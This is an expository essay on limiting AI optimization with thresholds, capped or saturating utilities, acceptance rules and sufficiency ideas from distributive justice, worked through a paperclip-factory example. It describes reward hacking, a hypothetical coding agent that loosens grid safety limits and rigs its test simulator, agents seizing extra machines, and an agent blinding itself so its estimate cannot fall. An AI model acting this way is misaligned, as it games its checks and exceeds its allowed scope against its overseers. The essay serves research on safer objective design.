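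Suppose the system starts with 1 each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. (These numbers are invented, but they fit the model.) As it shifts attention toward the proxy, all four reach 5 and the total peaks at 20, the highest possible. If it continues until the proxy can go no higher, revenue and engagement are each about 7.1, the other two are at 0, and the total is about 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

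Stopping when the proxy reaches 10 would give the best result, but a threshold alone doesn't guarantee that result. The threshold removes the system's reason to take more from diversity and well-being, but the goal would still allow the system to waste them, just as Bradley's bystander could waste vaccine. The designers would also have to know that 10 was where to stop.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under fairly general conditions, maximizing a fixed proxy that omits something people value will eventually leave them worse off than when the agent began. The loss has no limit if the neglected attributes can fall far enough. They suggest having the agent avoid side effects, or letting people revise the proxy as conditions change.

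### How far can optimization safely go?

The same rise and fall appears in experiments. In a study first released in 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges so they could check true quality throughout. They trained other reward models on its preferences and optimized against those. The gold reward first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then leveled off and fell.

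Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied a simpler form of optimization called best-of-n, in which a language model writes n responses and a reward model picks one. They proved that, under common conditions, the expected true reward either moves in one direction as n increases or changes direction exactly once. In the worrying case, it rises to a peak, called the hacking threshold, and then declines. Their algorithm for finding the peak needs samples of the true reward. In one test, only the top 5% of the reward model's scores were wrong, yet choosing less greedily among the responses raised the true reward by about 10% once n reached about 50.

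An agent can't tell from its own proxy score when true quality has peaked. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that true quality may start to fall while the proxy score is still improving, so a stopping rule needs evidence that the optimization process can't influence. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that weaker optimization doesn't fix an unreliable measure, and recommends both limiting drift and changing the reward itself.

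How much optimization a measure can bear depends on how much data went into it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a rule for a reward model trained on M comparisons and a language model allowed to diverge from the original by K. The achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

Once the divergence K passes log M, where M is the number of comparisons in the training data, more divergence brings no further true improvement and risks exploiting errors. The limit on optimization should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data. In a test of this rule, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the preferences, and much smaller models were trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak improvement fitted √(log M) closely, although log M without the square root did almost as well in some tests. By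 the square-root formula, the 500-fold increase in data across this range raises the achievable improvement by only about 40%. This result supports a limit and gives designers a way to estimate where it should be. But the preferences came from another AI model, and human preferences may be less regular.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a more pessimistic argument about very capable agents. Its example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and scores well when there are few outages and the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designers could forbid this once they had thought of it, but they can't list every such failure in advance. In the model, a safe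 objective has to contain enough information to identify a huge number of safe outcomes, in case most turn out to be unattainable. Marklund and colleagues suggest that this might take millions or billions of terabytes.

Their main theorem assumes that the value of one outcome tells the agent nothing about the value of another. That is too pessimistic, since someone who dislikes one blackout will probably dislike the next. They argue that grouping similar outcomes wouldn't reduce the burden much, but they analyse only an extreme form of grouping. If the theorem's assumptions do hold, putting a threshold in the goal doesn't avoid its conclusion. The theorem allows objectives that give many outcomes the same score, so it also covers a maximizer with a sufficiency objective.

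In their model, limiting optimization itself helps. They prove that, even with little information about what people want, there is a proxy and a moderate amount of optimization that together do better than the best policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment, a result they call Goldilocks' law. The theorem doesn't give designers a way to find that amount. A quantilizer, which samples from the top fraction of a trusted distribution of actions instead of taking the top action, limits optimization in a similar way.

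### Robust satisficing

A designer who can't say how likely various errors are might at least ask how large an error each plan could survive. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer and decision theorist, developed this approach, and he and the psychologist Barry Schwartz have defended it as a standard for rational choice under the name *robust satisficing*. The agent sets a threshold for the outcome and picks the plan that would still meet it under the largest error in the agent's model of the world. (Reverdy and colleagues use the same name for something else, a threshold on each observed reward instead of on the average.)

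Suppose plan A should deliver 150 paperclips but could lose 20 for every unit of error in the model, while plan B should deliver 120 and could lose 5 per unit. If the office needs 100, plan A can withstand 2.5 units of error and plan B can withstand 4, so the agent chooses B even though A's estimated output is higher. If the office needs 115, A can withstand 1.75 units and B only 1, so the agent chooses A.

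A more familiar cautious rule maximizes the worst outcome. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), for example, trains an agent against the worst reward function consistent with a given correlation to the proxy. To apply this rule to the paperclip plans, the designer has to state how large the error might be. Plan A has the better worst case if the error can't exceed 2 units, and plan B does if it can. With robust satisficing, the designer sets a threshold instead, which is easier when people know what they need but not how wrong their model is. The threshold may also be uncertain, and the choice between A and B can depend on it.

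Robust satisficing is itself a maximization, because the agent looks for the *most* robust plan. Ben-Haim and Schwartz can accept this, since they object to maximizing the outcome predicted by a doubtful model. This matters more for an AI agent, which would keep looking for a plan that withstands 4.1 units of error after finding one that withstands 4. The designer could add a second threshold and let the agent accept any plan that withstands at least 3 units. Plan B would then be good enough, and the agent could stop looking.

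## Ways to write a limit into an objective

To limit the number of paperclips an agent makes, designers can keep it maximizing but change its score, or they can give it a test that several plans may pass. This choice is similar to the one between the most robust plan and one that is robust enough.

Suppose the office manager's agent now runs one machine in a factory and has four plans. Each plan makes nothing if it fails.

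- Plan A runs the agent's own machine and makes 100 paperclips with probability 0.95.
- Plan B runs the same machine for longer and with more care, and makes 110 with probability 0.99.
- Plan C turns the whole plant over to paperclips and makes 1,000,000 with probability 0.5.
- Plan D makes 100 and seizes other machines to check and guard them, which raises the probability to 0.9999.

The manager would be happy with A or B and wants to avoid C and D.

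Let X be the number of paperclips a plan makes, t the threshold, E an expected value and P a probability. *Capped utility* counts paperclips only up to t, so the agent picks the plan with the highest E[min(X, t)]. An all-or-nothing score is 1 if X reaches t and 0 otherwise, so the agent picks the plan with the highest P(X ≥ t). A *saturating utility* such as 1 − e^(−αX) rises by less with each additional paperclip and never passes 1, and α sets how quickly it flattens.

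An *acceptance rule* permits every plan that passes a test, such as a minimum average or a minimum probability of success. A *target band* adds an upper limit, so a plan can also fail by scoring too high. Designers can also have the agent maximize one quantity while others only have to meet thresholds. The table applies each version to the four plans, with t = 100 and α = 0.05.

| Objective | A | B | C | D | Result |
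| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest average, E[X] | 95 | 108.9 | 500,000 | 99.99 | C |
| Capped utility, E[min(X, 100)] | 95 | 99 | 50 | 99.99 | D |
| Highest probability, P(X ≥ 100) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.9999 | D |
| Saturating utility, E[1 − e^(−0.05X)] | 0.944 | 0.986 | 0.500 | 0.993 | D |
| Average of at least 90 | yes | yes | yes | yes | Any plan |
| Probability of at least 0.95 | yes | yes | no | yes | A, B or D |
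| Probability between 0.94 and 0.96 | yes | no | no | no | A, or certain lotteries |
| Highest average, with at most a 1% chance of taking other machines | 95 | 108.9 | no | no | B, or a lottery |

Capped utility, the all-or-nothing score and the saturating utility are bounded functions that the agent maximizes, and here maximizing any of them requires plan D. The acceptance rules allow plan A, but most also allow D, and the rule on the average even allows C.

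### Bounded scores

A cap makes plan C unattractive, because a million paperclips count as only 100 and the plan fails half the time. The agent can then raise its score only by making failure less likely, as plan D does. *Mild optimization*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, warns that an AI rewarded only for painting one car pink may go to great lengths to raise its chance of success from 0.999 to 0.9999.

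Still, a bounded score makes extreme plans easier to discourage. Under capped utility, plan D beats plan B by only 0.99 of a paperclip. If the factory's staff had a 2% chance of stopping the seizure, or if the score fell by one paperclip for each seized machine, the agent would choose B. Without the cap, plan C beats B by nearly 500,000 paperclips, and changes this small would not alter the agent's choice.

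Capped utility and the all-or-nothing score rank these plans the same way because every plan makes either nothing or at least 100 paperclips. They differ on near misses. A fifth plan that made 99 paperclips for certain would have a capped utility of 99, far above plan C's 50, but an all-or-nothing score of 0, so an agent using the all-or-nothing score would prefer to gamble on plan C. That score suits a task in which falling one short is as bad as total failure, which isn't the case for an office that could manage with 99 paperclips.

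With a saturating utility, the agent's choice depends on α. At α = 0.05, a hundred paperclips already give a utility of 0.993, so certainty matters more than quantity. At 0.01, the ten extra paperclips in plan B are worth more than plan D's extra certainty, so the agent picks B. Below about 0.0064, it picks C. Utility is bounded in all three cases, so a bound alone doesn't make a goal modest. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends the same curve, but for how an AI values its own wealth.

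A saturating utility also never becomes flat. If plan C worked with probability 0.9999, it would tie with plan D under capped utility, but the saturating utility would favor C. A commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* drew a similar distinction with the curve X/(X + 1). An agent with that utility still prefers more without limit, though it cares less about small chances of huge gains. Armstrong suggested calling it a "bounded maximizer" and calling an agent whose score stops rising a "maximizer with a cutoff".

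### Capping the average

The satisficer in Armstrong's post is satisfied once the average number of paperclips, E[X], reaches 9. A commenter pointed out that this scores a plan by min(E[X], 9), which caps the average, whereas the more intuitive score is E[min(X, 9)], which caps the number of paperclips in each outcome before averaging.

The commenter's example is a gamble with a 10^−100 chance of producing 10^101 paperclips and otherwise none. Its average is 10^−100 × 10^101 = 10 paperclips, so capping the average at 9 gives it the highest possible score, the same as a plan that makes nine paperclips for certain. Capping each outcome before averaging keeps an enormous success from making up for all the failures. The lucky outcome then counts as 9, and the average is 9 × 10^−100, which is practically zero.

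For any plan,

E[min(X, t)] ≤ min(E[X], t).

The two sides are equal only if the plan's possible outcomes are all at or above t, or all at or below it. Capping the average never gives a plan a lower score than averaging the capped scores, and may give it a much higher one. With a cap of 100 on the average, plans B and C both get 100 and plan D gets 99.99. Plan C thus ranks above plan D, even though C fails half the time and D fails only once in 10,000 tries.

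Armstrong's 2017 post *Agents that don't become maximisers* considers agents that maximize f(E[U]), where U is a utility and f is another function. In the comments he notes that E[f(U)] is expected utility with f(U) as the utility. Standard decision theory therefore covers a cap on utility, but usually not a cap on expected utility.

### Tests that several plans can pass

An acceptance rule sets what *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) calls a range of acceptable outcomes. The designer must decide what the range applies to.

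Setting a minimum on the average number of paperclips works poorly. A minimum of 90 allows plan C, and a minimum of 100 is worse because it also rules out plans A and D. Those plans never make more than 100 paperclips, so they can average 100 only if they never fail. Plans B and C still pass because the surplus they make when they succeed offsets their failures.

Averages are more suitable when many small results add up. In Reverdy and colleagues' example, an animal needs a certain amount of food each day, so one bad foraging trip doesn't matter if the average trip brings in enough. When each result has to be adequate by itself, they test the probability of reaching a level instead. Their agent then has three settings: the level that a reward should reach, the probability with which an option should reach it, and how confident the agent must be that it does. For example, an agent can be 99%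 confident (the third setting) that a machine delivers enough paperclips 95% of the time (the second).

The two tests can also give different results for moderate plans. If rewards follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, the probability of reaching a level M depends only on (m − M)/σ. Suppose one machine averages 105 paperclips with a standard deviation of 10, and another averages 102 with a standard deviation of 1. For a level of 100, (m − M)/σ is 0.5 for the first machine and 2 for the second, so they reach 100 about 69% and 98% of the time. Requiring an average of at least 104 permits only the first machine, while requiring at least a 95% chance of reaching 100 permits only the second.

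The probability test rules out plan C on the menu but permits D. Arbital makes the same point about a rule that accepts any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of painting a car pink. A moderate plan passes, but so does one with a 0.99999999 chance. An agent that stops at the first acceptable plan might find A or D first. Another commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* observed that such an agent's choice depends on the order in which it meets the options, unlike the choice of a maximizer with a bounded score.

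The designer also has to decide when the test applies. If it applies only once, the agent can pick plan A, note that the probability is 0.95 and ignore a machine that jams an hour later. Armstrong warned in the discussion that if the estimate must never fall below the threshold, the agent could wait until it was high enough and then blind itself or switch itself off so that no new evidence could lower it. An agent that has just run plan A would refuse to count the paperclips, because there is a 5% chance of finding none.

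A better design applies the test again at each decision, to the options the agent has at that point. Before the agent counts its paperclips, the chance that it has 100 is 0.95 whether or not it counts them, so counting doesn't violate the rule. If the count comes up short, the agent has to find another acceptable plan, provided one exists.

### Target bands

Since a minimum allows extreme plans, adding a maximum seems natural. In *not all non maximisers become maximisers*, also from 2017, Armstrong describes a "doubly bounded satisficer" that tries to keep its expected utility between two numbers. In his example, the agent sees two random numbers between 0 and 1 and takes one as its utility. If both bounds are close to 1/2, the agent can choose at random, since that averages 1/2. If both are close to 2/3, the highest average it can get, it has to take the larger number nearly every time.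 The bounds therefore restrain an agent only if they exclude the best results it can achieve.

It also matters whether the designer puts the band on the number of paperclips or on the average. A band on the number, say from 100 to 105, excludes plans B and C because they overshoot. But if the agent maximizes its chance of landing in the band, it still picks plan D. A band of 90 to 110 on the average excludes plan C, but permits a lottery that carries out plan C once in 5,000 times and otherwise does nothing. The lottery averages 100 paperclips but produces any only once in 10,000 times.

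A band of 0.94 to 0.96 on the probability of success looks better, because plan A is the only one of the four that passes. However, the agent could draw lots, carrying out plan C 10% of the time and plan D the other 90%. Its probability of success is then

0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9999 ≈ 0.95.

The lottery passes, although it always ends in one of the two plans the manager wants to avoid. *Agents that don't become maximisers* describes this failure generally as a random mixture of an extreme plan and an inefficient one. A commenter suggested limiting the variance as well as the average, which would rule out this lottery because a small chance of a million paperclips makes the variance huge.

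No limit of this kind can rule out deliberate waste, though. The agent could carry out plan D and then throw the paperclips away about 5% of the time, which would give the office 100 paperclips with probability 0.95 and none otherwise, as plan A does. An objective that depends only on how many paperclips the office gets, and with what probability, scores the two plans equally. Armstrong concedes in the comments that an agent with a band can choose a maximizing sort of plan mixed with deliberate inefficiency, and so "isn't really any better" than an ordinary satisficer. For the agent to prefer plan A, its objective has to include something besides paperclips, such as what happens to the other machines.

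### Limits on several quantities

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to limit several quantities at once. The designer specifies an *aspiration set*, a region in which the average totals must lie. In one example, an agent should buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. As in Simon's choice between jobs, nobody has to weigh one quantity against another.

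The quantities can also be the probabilities of events. The paperclip agent could be required to have at least a 0.95 probability of making at least 100 paperclips and at most a 0.01 probability of taking anyone else's machine. Plans A and B pass, but plans C and D fail, as do the lottery between them and the version of D that throws paperclips away. This comes closest to what the manager wants, but only because the manager thought of the other machines. If plan D had seized the office's delivery vans instead, it would have passed.

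The method of Dima and colleagues guarantees that the agent meets its targets on average. Suppose an agent aims for an average of 100 paperclips, and a shipment of wire arrives half the time. The agent can make 0 to 300 paperclips with the wire and 0 to 100 without it, so its possible averages run from 0 to 200. The target is halfway up that range. In this simple case, their algorithm has the agent aim halfway up the range it faces once it knows whether the wire has arrived, which is 150 with the wire and 50 without. The average is 100, although the agent could have made exactly 100 in both cases. They suggest favoring actions that reduce this variation, which the designer can do without changing the target.

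Several thresholds can be combined into one. Armstrong proposed in the 2011 discussion that an agent with two minimums could track the smaller of its two margins above them and require the average of that smaller margin to be above zero. This is stricter than the original pair of requirements. Suppose a coin flip leaves the agent either 20 units above its paperclip minimum and 10 below its money minimum, or the reverse. Each margin averages +5, so the plan passes both original tests. But the smaller margin is −10 either way, so the plan fails the combined test. The result depends on whether the agent averages before or after taking the smaller margin, for the same reason as with capped utility.

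*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) keeps one quantity unlimited and puts thresholds on the rest. Its method, SITAlign, guides a language model as it writes, for instance by making a response as helpful as possible while keeping it harmless enough. Let Q₁ be the helpfulness expected of the finished response after a given next word, and Q₂ to Q_N the other expected scores. The method chooses probabilities π for the next word that

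maximize E[Q₁] − β₁ · KL(π ‖ π₀), subject to E[Qᵢ] ≥ βᵢ for i = 2, …, N.

Here π₀ is the original model, KL measures divergence from it, β₁ sets how much divergence counts, and the other βs are the thresholds. To solve the problem, the method gives each secondary score a weight that is zero if the score meets its threshold by a margin and becomes positive when the threshold restricts the solution. In a fixed weighted sum, by contrast, enough helpfulness could make up for any amount of harm.

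However, each threshold applies to an average. The paper's example harmlessness scale runs from −36 to 0, and a suitable threshold on it is −12. An even mixture of next words with expected scores of −2 and −22 would meet this threshold, although half of the resulting responses would be well below it.

Unlimited maximization also gives the agent a reason to use up whatever the thresholds allow. Suppose the paperclip agent maximizes its average output with at most a 1% chance of taking other machines, which the designer meant as a margin for accidents. If the agent has to pick a single plan, it picks B. If it can choose between plans at random, it carries out plan B 99% of the time and plan C, taking over the plant, 1% of the time, which raises the average from 108.9 to about 5,108.

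The designer could swap the objective and the constraint, so that the agent minimizes its effect on other machines subject to a 0.95 chance of making 100 paperclips. That removes the incentive to make more, but the agent would try to push its side effects as close to zero as possible. Arbital warns that this can also lead to strange behavior, especially if the measure of side effects has a flaw. In its example, where the goal is one pink car, it recommends that the agent settle for a fairly low impact as well as for one car.

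## Setting the threshold and answering the charge that it is arbitrary

Every sufficiency objective contains at least one number that somebody has to choose, such as 100 paperclips or a 0.95 chance of success. A critic can ask why 100 paperclips should count as enough when 99 do not, since nobody in the office would notice the difference. They can also ask why the 101st should be worth nothing if the 100th was worth something. A designer who smoothed out the jump between 99 and 100 would still have to answer the second question. Philosophers have argued about both questions most fully in the theory of distributive justice, which concerns how much of various goods people should have.

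### Enough in distributive justice

In *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that what matters morally is whether people have enough, and that inequality doesn't matter in itself. He observed that the gap between the well-to-do and the rich seldom troubles people. His doctrine of sufficiency recommends that as many people as possible have enough. *Thresholds in Distributive Justice* (Timmer, 2021) quotes a phrase for this aim, "to maximize the incidence of sufficiency."

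As *Why not More Equality?* explains, philosophers usually follow Paula Casal's 2007 division of the view into two theses. The positive thesis stresses the importance of living above some threshold, and the negative thesis denies that certain further requirements, such as equality, matter. Casal's main target was the negative thesis. According to *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?* (2007), a blog post on the article, Casal concluded that sufficiency can supplement equality and priority but not replace them. (Priority is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is.)

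The philosopher Richard Arneson objected that any threshold is arbitrary because well-being varies continuously. He asked of any such line, "Why here and not higher or lower?" Benbaji (2006), in *Sufficiency or Priority?*, shows that the answer depends on what happens at the threshold. In a weak version of the doctrine, a person's priority shrinks gradually as they approach the threshold and reaches zero there. The exact position matters little, and a defender can raise the threshold if it seems too low. In a strong version, such as Roger Crisp's, people just below the threshold have absolute priority over people just above it. Raising the threshold then creates a new problem, because people who are already doing well get absolute priority over those doing slightly better.

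A designer can smooth the jump in an all-or-nothing score in the same way. Suppose the score for x paperclips is 1 − (1 − x/100)² up to 100, and 1 beyond that. The first paperclip adds about 0.02 and the hundredth adds 0.0001, so it hardly matters whether the designer chose 99 or 100.

A jump in value at the threshold can lead to bad rankings. Timmer discusses Liam Shields's objection to counting how many people have enough. With a threshold of 100, this count favors raising one person from 99 to 100 over raising another from 1 to 99. An all-or-nothing score has the same flaw when it ranks a gamble that might reach the threshold above a guaranteed 99 paperclips.

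Timmer replies that reaching the threshold can have some value of its own without overriding everything else. In one of Timmer's examples, the threshold is 10, and two people can have 9 and 8, 10 and 7, or 10 and 1. Someone who holds this view can rank 10 and 7 first and 10 and 1 last. A bonus of 2 for each person who reaches 10 produces this ranking, because the totals are then 17, 19 and 13. A designer could add a small bonus like this to capped utility if the hundredth paperclip completes something, such as a set of folders.

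Other philosophers use several thresholds. According to Davies (2023), in *What Do ‘Humans’ Need?*, Benbaji sets one of his at the capacities that make someone a person, including rationality. Robert Huseby has also defended using more than one. *What is Wrong with Sufficiency?* (2019) argues that this solves a dilemma for single thresholds, since a low one ignores large inequalities above it and a high one gives urgent claims to people who are comfortable. An office might likewise need 60 paperclips to send out its contracts and 100 to file everything else as well. A score of 0.9 at 60 and 1 at 100 would describe that need better than a single threshold would.

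In *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism*, Shields (2012) gives up the claim that nothing above the threshold matters. He holds that we have weighty reasons to secure enough for people, and that the reasons for giving them more are different once they have enough. Huseby (2017) finds it plausible that this is a minimal form of the priority view, with one large shift instead of many small ones.

Shields's reply is attractive in ethics, where the extra benefits go to people, but copying it could be dangerous in an AI agent. Suppose each paperclip adds 1 to the score up to 100 and only 0.01 after that. Plan C, which takes over the whole factory for a 0.5 chance of a million paperclips, then scores

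0.5 × (100 + 0.01 × 999,900) ≈ 5,050.

None of the other three plans scores more than 100. A small reward above the threshold is enough to bring back the behavior that the threshold was meant to prevent. Shifting is safer if the agent, once it has 100 paperclips, turns to something different, such as returning the machine on time.

The flat part of the score therefore needs its own defense, which is easier to give for an office than for a society. Timmer's most straightforward reply to the arbitrariness charge is that people sometimes know what a good is for. If all that matters is being well nourished, food beyond that point adds nothing. Likewise, if the paperclips are for 100 reports, the 101st adds nothing. Even if an extra paperclip would be slightly useful, the manager can accept that loss in exchange for an agent with no reason to take over the factory.

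A flat score doesn't rule out a surplus, though. Frankfurt, as quoted by Shields, wrote that "enough" is about "meeting a standard rather than … reaching a limit". *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* argues that defenders of sufficiency should also accept an upper limit on what people have. A designer who uses a target band must justify its upper limit separately, perhaps by the size of the storeroom.

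Some defenders of sufficiency answer that their rivals have to choose numbers too. Shields mentions an argument by Shepley Orr that the problem of setting a threshold applies equally to the priority view, whose defenders have to specify how much more a benefit matters at each level. Similarly, if a maximizer's objective includes both paperclips and damage to machines, somebody has to decide how many paperclips a broken machine is worth.

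### Where the number can come from

The most obvious source for the threshold is the person who made the request. But people often ask for a round number, or for however many come in a box, and they rarely say how certain they want to be of getting it. *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions* (Bordley and LiCalzi, 2000) contrasts government contractors, who often have exact specifications to satisfy, with commercial firms, which usually have to guess what their customers require. A manager who asks for 100 paperclips could be giving a specification or a guess, so the agent may have to ask what the paperclips are for.

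An engineering requirement can provide the non-arbitrary threshold that Arneson couldn't find in well-being. A 99-metre bridge is useless over a river 100 metres wide. Davies makes a similar point about people's lives, where the difference between an obstacle that is just manageable and one that is just overwhelming may sound small but matter a great deal.

Legal limits are often less natural. If the law allows a factory to emit 50 units of a pollutant, 49 may be nearly as harmful as 51, and lawmakers may have chosen 50 partly as a compromise. The limit still gives everyone the same number to plan around. But an agent that treats compliance as complete success has no reason to emit less than 50, even if it could do so at no cost.

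A cost calculation, like the one behind the seller's threshold of 0.8, gives a good reason for choosing a particular threshold, but its accuracy depends on which costs the designers include. If they count the agent's electricity but forget the disruption to the factory, they will set the threshold too high.

A threshold based on past performance is one that somebody has already met, but luck may have helped them. Suppose a machine's daily output varies at random, with no trend and no ties. If the threshold is the machine's median output, it will miss about half the time. If the threshold is the best of the last ten days, it will miss ten times out of eleven, because the new day is equally likely to rank anywhere among the eleven. Past records can also be wrong. If an earlier agent inflated its count, an honest successor may be unable to match it.

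Designers can also base the threshold on ordinary human behavior, for example by asking the agent to match the 90th percentile of human buyers with the same budget. One buyer in ten does at least that well, so the target is realistic if the agent has similar opportunities. However, a percentile only measures how unusual a result is, so a high one may still not meet anyone's needs. If nearly all of those buyers order too little, the 90th percentile may be too little as well.

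### Thresholds that are out of reach

Any of these methods can produce a threshold that no acceptable plan meets. If the manager requires a 0.999 chance of 100 paperclips, plans A and B fail and the only plan that passes is D, which seizes other machines to guard the output. This is worse than a threshold that no plan meets, which would leave the agent with nothing to do, because the agent is now left with the plan that the manager most wants to avoid.

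Widerquist (2010), in *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum*, describes a similar problem for societies. If helping people below the threshold always comes before small benefits to people above it, society has to spend all its spare resources on harder and harder cases, because rare diseases and hard-to-prevent accidents will keep pushing some people below. The minimum then becomes a maximum, since nothing is left for anyone to consume above it. Similarly, an agent that must be *certain* of 100 paperclips always has another unlikely accident to guard against. Requiring a probability below 1 solves this only if ordinary plans can reach that probability.

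The designer has to say what the agent should do if no option meets the threshold. The natural fallback is to get as close as possible. Davies discusses a similar problem for people with severe cognitive disabilities who could never reach a threshold based on autonomy. Some philosophers reply that bringing them closer is still valuable. Davies objects that the threshold was justified by the large difference that crossing it makes, which doesn't explain why getting closer should matter to someone who can never cross it. In practical cases, whether getting close helps depends on the task. Making 90 paperclips is almost as useful as making 100, but building 90 metres of a bridge over a 100-metre river is much less useful than finishing it.

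If an agent can't reach its threshold, telling it to get as close as possible gives it a maximizing objective again. An agent that can make 300 paperclips and has an order for a billion will behave much like one with no threshold. For a capable agent, stopping and telling the manager is a safer fallback, though it causes some delay.

If the threshold is a share of the best result, such as 90% of it, a critic can rightly object that the agent still has to find the best plan to know what is attainable. But if the threshold is fixed at, say, 100, one plan that reaches 100 proves that the threshold is attainable, and the agent can stop looking. Showing that *no* plan reaches it may take an exhaustive search, but the designer can settle for good evidence. If at least 1% of plans were acceptable, the chance that 500 randomly drawn plans would all fail is less than 1%. After 500 failures, the agent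 can therefore report that acceptable plans are probably rare without knowing which plan is best.

### When nobody knows the threshold

People can often say roughly, but not exactly, how much is enough. Timmer points out that nobody needed a precise poverty line to see that many survivors of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami lacked basic necessities. Timmer suggests treating unclear cases near a line as below it, putting the burden of proof on whoever says they are above it, or leaving them to decision-makers' judgment. Another approach is to assign probabilities to the possible thresholds.

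Let T be the unknown threshold and F(x) the probability that T is at most x, which is the probability that x paperclips are enough. Let X be the number of paperclips a plan makes. If X and T are independent, the plan's chance of making enough is

P(X ≥ T) = Σ P(X = x) · F(x) = E[F(X)],

where the sum runs over the possible values of x. The right-hand side is an expected utility with F as the utility function. An agent that maximizes its chance of meeting an unknown threshold therefore makes the same choices as one that maximizes the average of F. Erio Castagnoli and Marco LiCalzi gave a similar result in 1996. Bordley and LiCalzi proved it for Leonard Savage's axioms, a standard set of conditions on rational choice, and concluded that nobody could tell the two kinds of agent apart by whether they obey the axioms.

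Suppose the manager thinks the office needs between 80 and 120 paperclips, with every number in that range equally likely. Then F is 0 up to 80, rises by 0.025 with each additional paperclip until it reaches 1 at 120, and stays there. The table gives each plan's chance of making enough.

| Plan | Paperclips if it works | Chance that it works | Threshold known to be 100 | Threshold between 80 and 120 |
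| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.475 |
| B | 110 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.743 |
| C | 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 100 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.49995 |

Uncertainty makes the agent switch from plan D to plan B, because ten more paperclips now help more than D's extra reliability. But plan C has also moved slightly ahead of D. If the agent could use the seized machines to make 120 paperclips with probability 0.9999, it would. It still values additional paperclips up to 120, and it still prefers a higher probability of having enough.

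The result also works in reverse. Any bounded score that never falls as the number of paperclips rises can serve as F once the designer rescales it to run from 0 to 1 (some scores with jumps also need an adjustment at the exact point of the jump). Capped utility with a cap of 100 corresponds to a threshold equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The score of 0.9 at 60 paperclips and 1 at 100 corresponds to a 90% chance that the office needs 60 and a 10% chance that it needs 100. The saturating utility 1 − e^(−αX) corresponds to an exponential distribution with an average threshold of 1/α. If α is 0.01, the average is 100, but no number of paperclips is certain to be enough, so the score never becomes flat.

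This gives the designer a better answer to the charge that the threshold is arbitrary. The designer can use the shape of the score to express a belief about how many paperclips the office needs, and records of how many it uses can support or correct that belief. Bordley and LiCalzi suggest that people may find it easier to say roughly how likely various targets are than to state their utilities.

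The formula fails if the agent's output and the threshold depend on the same thing. Suppose half of all months are busy, when the office needs 150 paperclips and the supplier can send only 100. In quiet months the office needs 50 and the supplier can send 200. The office gets enough half the time, but treating supply and need as independent gives 75%. Bordley and LiCalzi handle such cases by setting a separate target for each situation and weighting each result by how likely its situation is. *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility* also finds that a utility function over several attributes can't always be expressed in terms of targets.

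Planning further ahead adds uncertainty. In one of Bordley and LiCalzi's models, the average target drifts at random, so its variance grows with time. Suppose this month's need averages 100 paperclips with a standard deviation of 10, and the average drifts by a standard deviation of 10 each month. The need three months from now will then have a standard deviation of 20. A 95% chance of having enough takes about 116 paperclips this month but about 133 in three months, so an agent that plans further ahead has a reason to keep a larger stock.

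### Thresholds that move

The German economist Reinhard Selten developed Simon's adjustable aspiration level into *aspiration adaptation theory*, in work that began with Heinz Sauermann in 1962. Selten's decision-maker has several goals, such as profit and market share, with a target level for each and no common scale for trading them off. If the current levels are attainable, the decision-maker raises the most urgent one that can go up a step. If they aren't, the decision-maker lowers one of them. The process ends when the levels are attainable and none can be raised another step.

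That process is a poor way to limit an AI agent, though it may describe realistically how a firm plans without a single measure of success. With only one goal, the process climbs to the highest attainable step, which is close to what a maximizer would choose.

The same thing happens over time if a threshold rises after every success. Suppose it starts at 100 paperclips and goes up by 10% each time the agent meets it. If the agent can make at most 250, the threshold reaches about 259 after ten successes. If each failure undoes one increase, the threshold then alternates between about 236 and 259, on either side of the maximum. If the agent can instead take over the factory and then other plants, the threshold passes a million after 97 successes, even though the agent is only trying to make enough at every step.

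Some adjustments to a target are harmless. Bordley and LiCalzi consider a person who raises the target when evaluating a promising option and lowers it for a poor one. Suppose the original target is 100 and the person moves it halfway toward the option being evaluated. A plan for 200 paperclips must then meet a target of 150 and passes, while a plan for 80 must meet a target of 90 and fails. Both verdicts are the same as under the original target, because moving the target only part of the way toward an option never carries it past that option. Verdicts can change if the person keeps the new target for the next decision. After the plan for 200, a plan for 120 would have to meet a target of 135 and would fail, although it would have passed under the original target.

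A designer who wants the threshold to adapt can put a ceiling on it, or let it follow the office's needs instead of the agent's success. If the office hires more staff and uses 130 paperclips a month, the threshold should rise. But the agent's deliveries can still affect measured need, since people with a drawer full of paperclips may use them more freely.

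## Choosing among plans that are all good enough

An agent that only has to meet a threshold, called a satisficer, may have many ways to meet it, and some of them may be terrible. In an example Armstrong gave in 2015, an agent needs an expected utility of 0.5 and can get more than that by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. The agent would also succeed if it first sent out a second agent to turn the universe into cream cheese, or if it forced people on Reddit to invent creative ways of pressing the button. Armstrong concluded that a satisficer's behavior is undefined, and that designers who want it to do only the minimum have to build that in.

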